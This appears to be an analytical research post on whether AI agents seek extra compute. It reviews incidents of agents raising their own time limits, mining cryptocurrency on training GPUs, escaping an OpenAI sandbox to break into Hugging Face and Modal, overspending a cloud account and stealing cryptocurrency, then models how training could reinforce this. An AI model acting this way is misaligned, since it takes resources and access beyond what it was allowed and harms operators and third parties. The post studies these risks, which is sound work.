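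When one set of experiments hit the time limit, the agent changed the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster. In another run, it added a command that made the program relaunch itself repeatedly until it crashed. The developers noticed both edits and thought such attempts were easy to spot and fix. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the developers' account as one of 26 stories about surprising AI behaviour. Some people worked on both the agent and the paper, so the account is first-hand but not independent.

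Of these cases, the agent's attempt to get a longer time limit comes closest to treating compute as an instrumental goal, since its experiments needed more time. But the agent's job included editing code, and the limit was in code it could edit. Programmers often respond to a timeout error by raising the timeout, and a model that has learned from their code may do the same. The extra hours would also have gone to the experiments, not to the model's own reasoning. The program that relaunched itself looks more like a bug than an attempt to get more computing power.

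### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

ROME is an agent that Alibaba trained for software work and other multi-step tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder.

The alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team compared the alert times with the training records and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that it had started the actions itself. The team also found that the agent had mined cryptocurrency on GPUs provided for training, although no task included or required mining.

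The machine in Minsky's story takes everyone else's compute for its task, whereas ROME diverted compute from its own training to unrelated cryptocurrency mining. *Let It Flow* calls the agent's unauthorised actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but "instrumental" is hard to justify for the mining. Coins could in principle pay for more computers, but the paper does not report that the agent bought any or had a reason for mining. A language model was probably trained on many accounts of attackers installing mining software on other people's servers, and it may occasionally reproduce such an attack over a long training run.

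The firewall's records match the model's logs, which is fairly good evidence that the agent was responsible. There is little evidence about scale, because the account omits both the amount of compute lost and the share of episodes involved. The team responded by building training tasks with hidden security temptations, along with examples of an agent completing those tasks safely.

### Three cases from 2026

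In May 2026, an operator asked an agent to scan DN42, a hobbyists' computer network, and gave it direct access to Amazon's cloud with no spending limit. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that the agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each and ran up a bill of $6,531 within 24 hours. A small server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job.

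Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894, and the operator asked the hobbyists for donations. Nobody had to approve the rental, and the cost fell on the operator, so compute was close to free for the agent. An agent that has no wish for compute can still overbuy if it is bad at estimating what a job needs, and five oversized servers for a small scan look like a bad estimate.

A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The tests ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of the sandbox and broke into outside services, including parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

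The agents first reached the internet on 8 July and got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July, and concluded that the agents had been trying to solve their test tasks. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that an agent broke into a sandbox on the cloud platform Modal and used it as a base for the wider attack. Nobody had given the agent this computing resource, but it used the sandbox for its position on the network, and neither account says it used the sandbox to do more thinking.

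In the last case, a test described in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, an agent took someone else's cryptocurrency to pay the network fees for its task. An agent that takes money to pay a fee might also take money to rent a server, although there is no report that this one did.

### Able to take compute, or inclined to

An agent may be able to take computing resources without being inclined to. Suppose testers measure its ability by telling it to obtain a server it has no permission to use, and it succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts. To measure its inclination, they must give it some other task, leave the same opportunity open and count how often it takes the server unasked. If it does so in 2 of 100 runs, the first result is a poor guide to its everyday behaviour.

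The testers could then vary how useful the server is for the task. An agent that takes the server only when the task needs more computing power is treating compute as a means to complete the task. If it takes the server just as often when the task needs no extra power, it may be repeating a habit or have some other use for the machine. ROME's mining would be an example of the second case.

The AI Scientist and ROME are evidence of what AI agents are inclined to do, because nobody had asked either to take anything. Dharna and colleagues wanted behaviour that had turned up during unrelated work, so they mostly excluded staged tests of whether a model would manipulate or coerce people. The OpenAI incident is only partly evidence of inclination, because OpenAI had asked its agents to exploit security flaws and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It had not asked them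 to attack real companies. Their willingness to do so is worrying, but customers use models with safeguards that those agents lacked.

These accounts don't show how often agents could have taken extra computing resources but didn't, because people rarely write up runs in which the agent kept to its time limit. Five incidents in 10,000 runs would suggest a much stronger tendency to take extra resources than five in 10 million.

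### How training might produce compute-seeking

More compute helps with many tasks, so a strategy of getting more of it should often raise an agent's score. If training rewards the score, it should reinforce the strategy. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, makes this step precise. In its simplest form it is

Δz = Cov(z, w) / w̄

where z is a trait, Δz the change in its average over one round of selection, w the reward and w̄ the average reward. Cov(z, w) is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to earn more.

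A hypothetical agent extends its own time limit in 2% of its attempts. It succeeds in 60% of those attempts and 40% of the others. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.404, and the covariance between extending the limit and reward is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.0039. If each attempt is then copied in proportion to its reward, the share with an extension rises by the covariance divided by the average reward, or about one percentage point, to 3%. After ten such rounds, the share is 54%. Real training changes a model's parameters in a more complicated way, but it also increases the share.

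The formula also applies to ROME. If mining slows the task, so that attempts with mining succeed 35% of the time instead of 40%, selection reduces their share of all attempts from 2% to about 0.5% in ten rounds. If mining has no effect on success, their share stays the same. Neither case explains how the behaviour arose, but in both it is unlikely that the reward was steadily strengthening it.

A trait can change during training even if it isn't part of the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment on features, which are patterns of activity inside a model's network. The reward depended only on correct answers to school mathematics problems, yet the Price equation accurately predicted how the features' average activity changed over 20 training steps. The features levelled off early, while accuracy kept improving. The experiment supports the mechanism, but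 taking a server is a far more complicated trait than a pattern of activity, so it remains unclear whether the mechanism extends to compute-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to measure such pressures in general. Apollo Research studies whether AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and its co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper's framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, uses numbers to describe which parts of training make a trait more common. Van der Weij and colleagues argue that developers need to know this to remove the cause of a bad trait instead of treating its symptoms.

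Varied training may do much to favour reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will be rewarded and does that. The forum post *Physics of RL* illustrates this with a toy mathematical model. If 10,000 successful attempts are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced at most 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, the trick is reinforced at most 10 times, while reward-seeking can still be reinforced 10,000 times because it can work in all of them. In the toy model, even a very rare tendency to seek reward can become dominant if training is varied enough.

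A commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also works across environments and is not reward-seeking. The same objection applies to compute. Getting more computing time might be a general strategy, but so are checking one's work and writing faster code, which are available in far more environments. A variety of environments therefore favours general strategies, but not the dangerous ones in particular.

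### Evidence about reward, and how far it reaches

There is some direct evidence that training can increase reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They then trained each version on invented documents to believe that the grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as the users, wanted something else. Versions from later in the run more often chose what the grader wanted.

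Højmark and colleagues start from the problem that a model can do the right thing for the wrong reason. They cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. An agent that raises time limits could be similar. It might have learned that computing time is useful, or only to enter a bigger number after a timeout message, and its behavior would look the same either way until the situation changed.

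The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, forum user vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the finding about o3, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

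All of this work is about reward. It implies an appetite for compute only if more compute would raise the reward, the model has learned this, and the model can identify a way to get more. Even then, the classic reward-seeker described in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* would have no use for compute that arrived after the grade, because it seeks a high reward on the current episode, the single task it is being graded on. Minsky's machine has no such limit because its one task may never end.

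Researchers could adapt the method used on o3 to test compute directly. They could teach one copy of a model that longer runs get better grades and another that longer runs get worse grades, then give both the same task and a time limit they can edit. If only the first copy extended the limit, it would be treating time as a means to reward. If both did, habit would be the better explanation.

### Why the tendency may stay weak

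For most models, someone else sets the compute budget and software enforces it, so an inclination to take more makes no difference. It matters once an agent can change its own limits, as the AI Scientist could with its time limit, or can pay for more compute, as the agent that scanned DN42 could through its cloud account. Thompson (2026), in *Sui, Alibaba Cloud Explore Stablecoin Payments for AI Agents*, reports on a plan to let agents pay for cloud services call by call, although its backers have disclosed few of the terms. A long-running agent with such an account would make purchasing decisions constantly, and its owner might check the bill only once a month.

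Training also gives a model few chances to learn to take extra compute, and it gave R1-Zero none. If one task in 100 offers a way to get more compute, training has a hundredth as many chances to reinforce taking it as it would if every task did. This protection weakens as developers train agents on realistic computer systems, where limits can be badly enforced. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four kinds of environment with built-in loopholes, such as a reward the model could tamper with. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. None of the four loopholes involved computing power, but an editable time limit is a similar kind of loophole.

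Models don't always learn to use more of a resource when using it carries no penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards for small models that answer questions with the help of a search tool. Two of the rewards gave partial credit for an answer that overlapped with the correct one. In the longest run, models trained on these two made fewer searches and used fewer tokens as their reward rose. With the third reward, which credited only exact answers, searches and token use stayed high. The best model in that run was one of those that had reduced their use, and it answered 35% of questions exactly, up from about 9% before training. Small changes to what counts as success can evidently determine whether training increases or reduces a model's use of compute.

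A model may also be unable to tell that more compute would help. Unless the software reports how many tokens are left, the model has to estimate the number, and today's models are poor at judging how much effort a task needs. An agent that has to make a cloud budget last for weeks would have much better information, because it would see what each purchase cost and achieved, and training could reward it for buying well. But the same training can teach it to save money if the reward includes a penalty for using compute, like the one some developers now apply to tokens.

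The developer can penalise an agent only for compute that appears in the accounts, so an hour on a rented server lowers the reward while an hour on a stranger's server does not. A larger penalty leads the agent to use less of its own budget, but also gives it more reason to use other people's machines, unless it expects to be caught and punished. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar accidental omission in fusion research. A trained controller kept the plasma in a reactor stable by using magnetic coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. This put heavy mechanical strain on the machine, which the reward did not take into account. The fusion researchers removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it. A developer whose agent is using other people's servers first has to notice, and ROME's team had seen no warning in its training curves.
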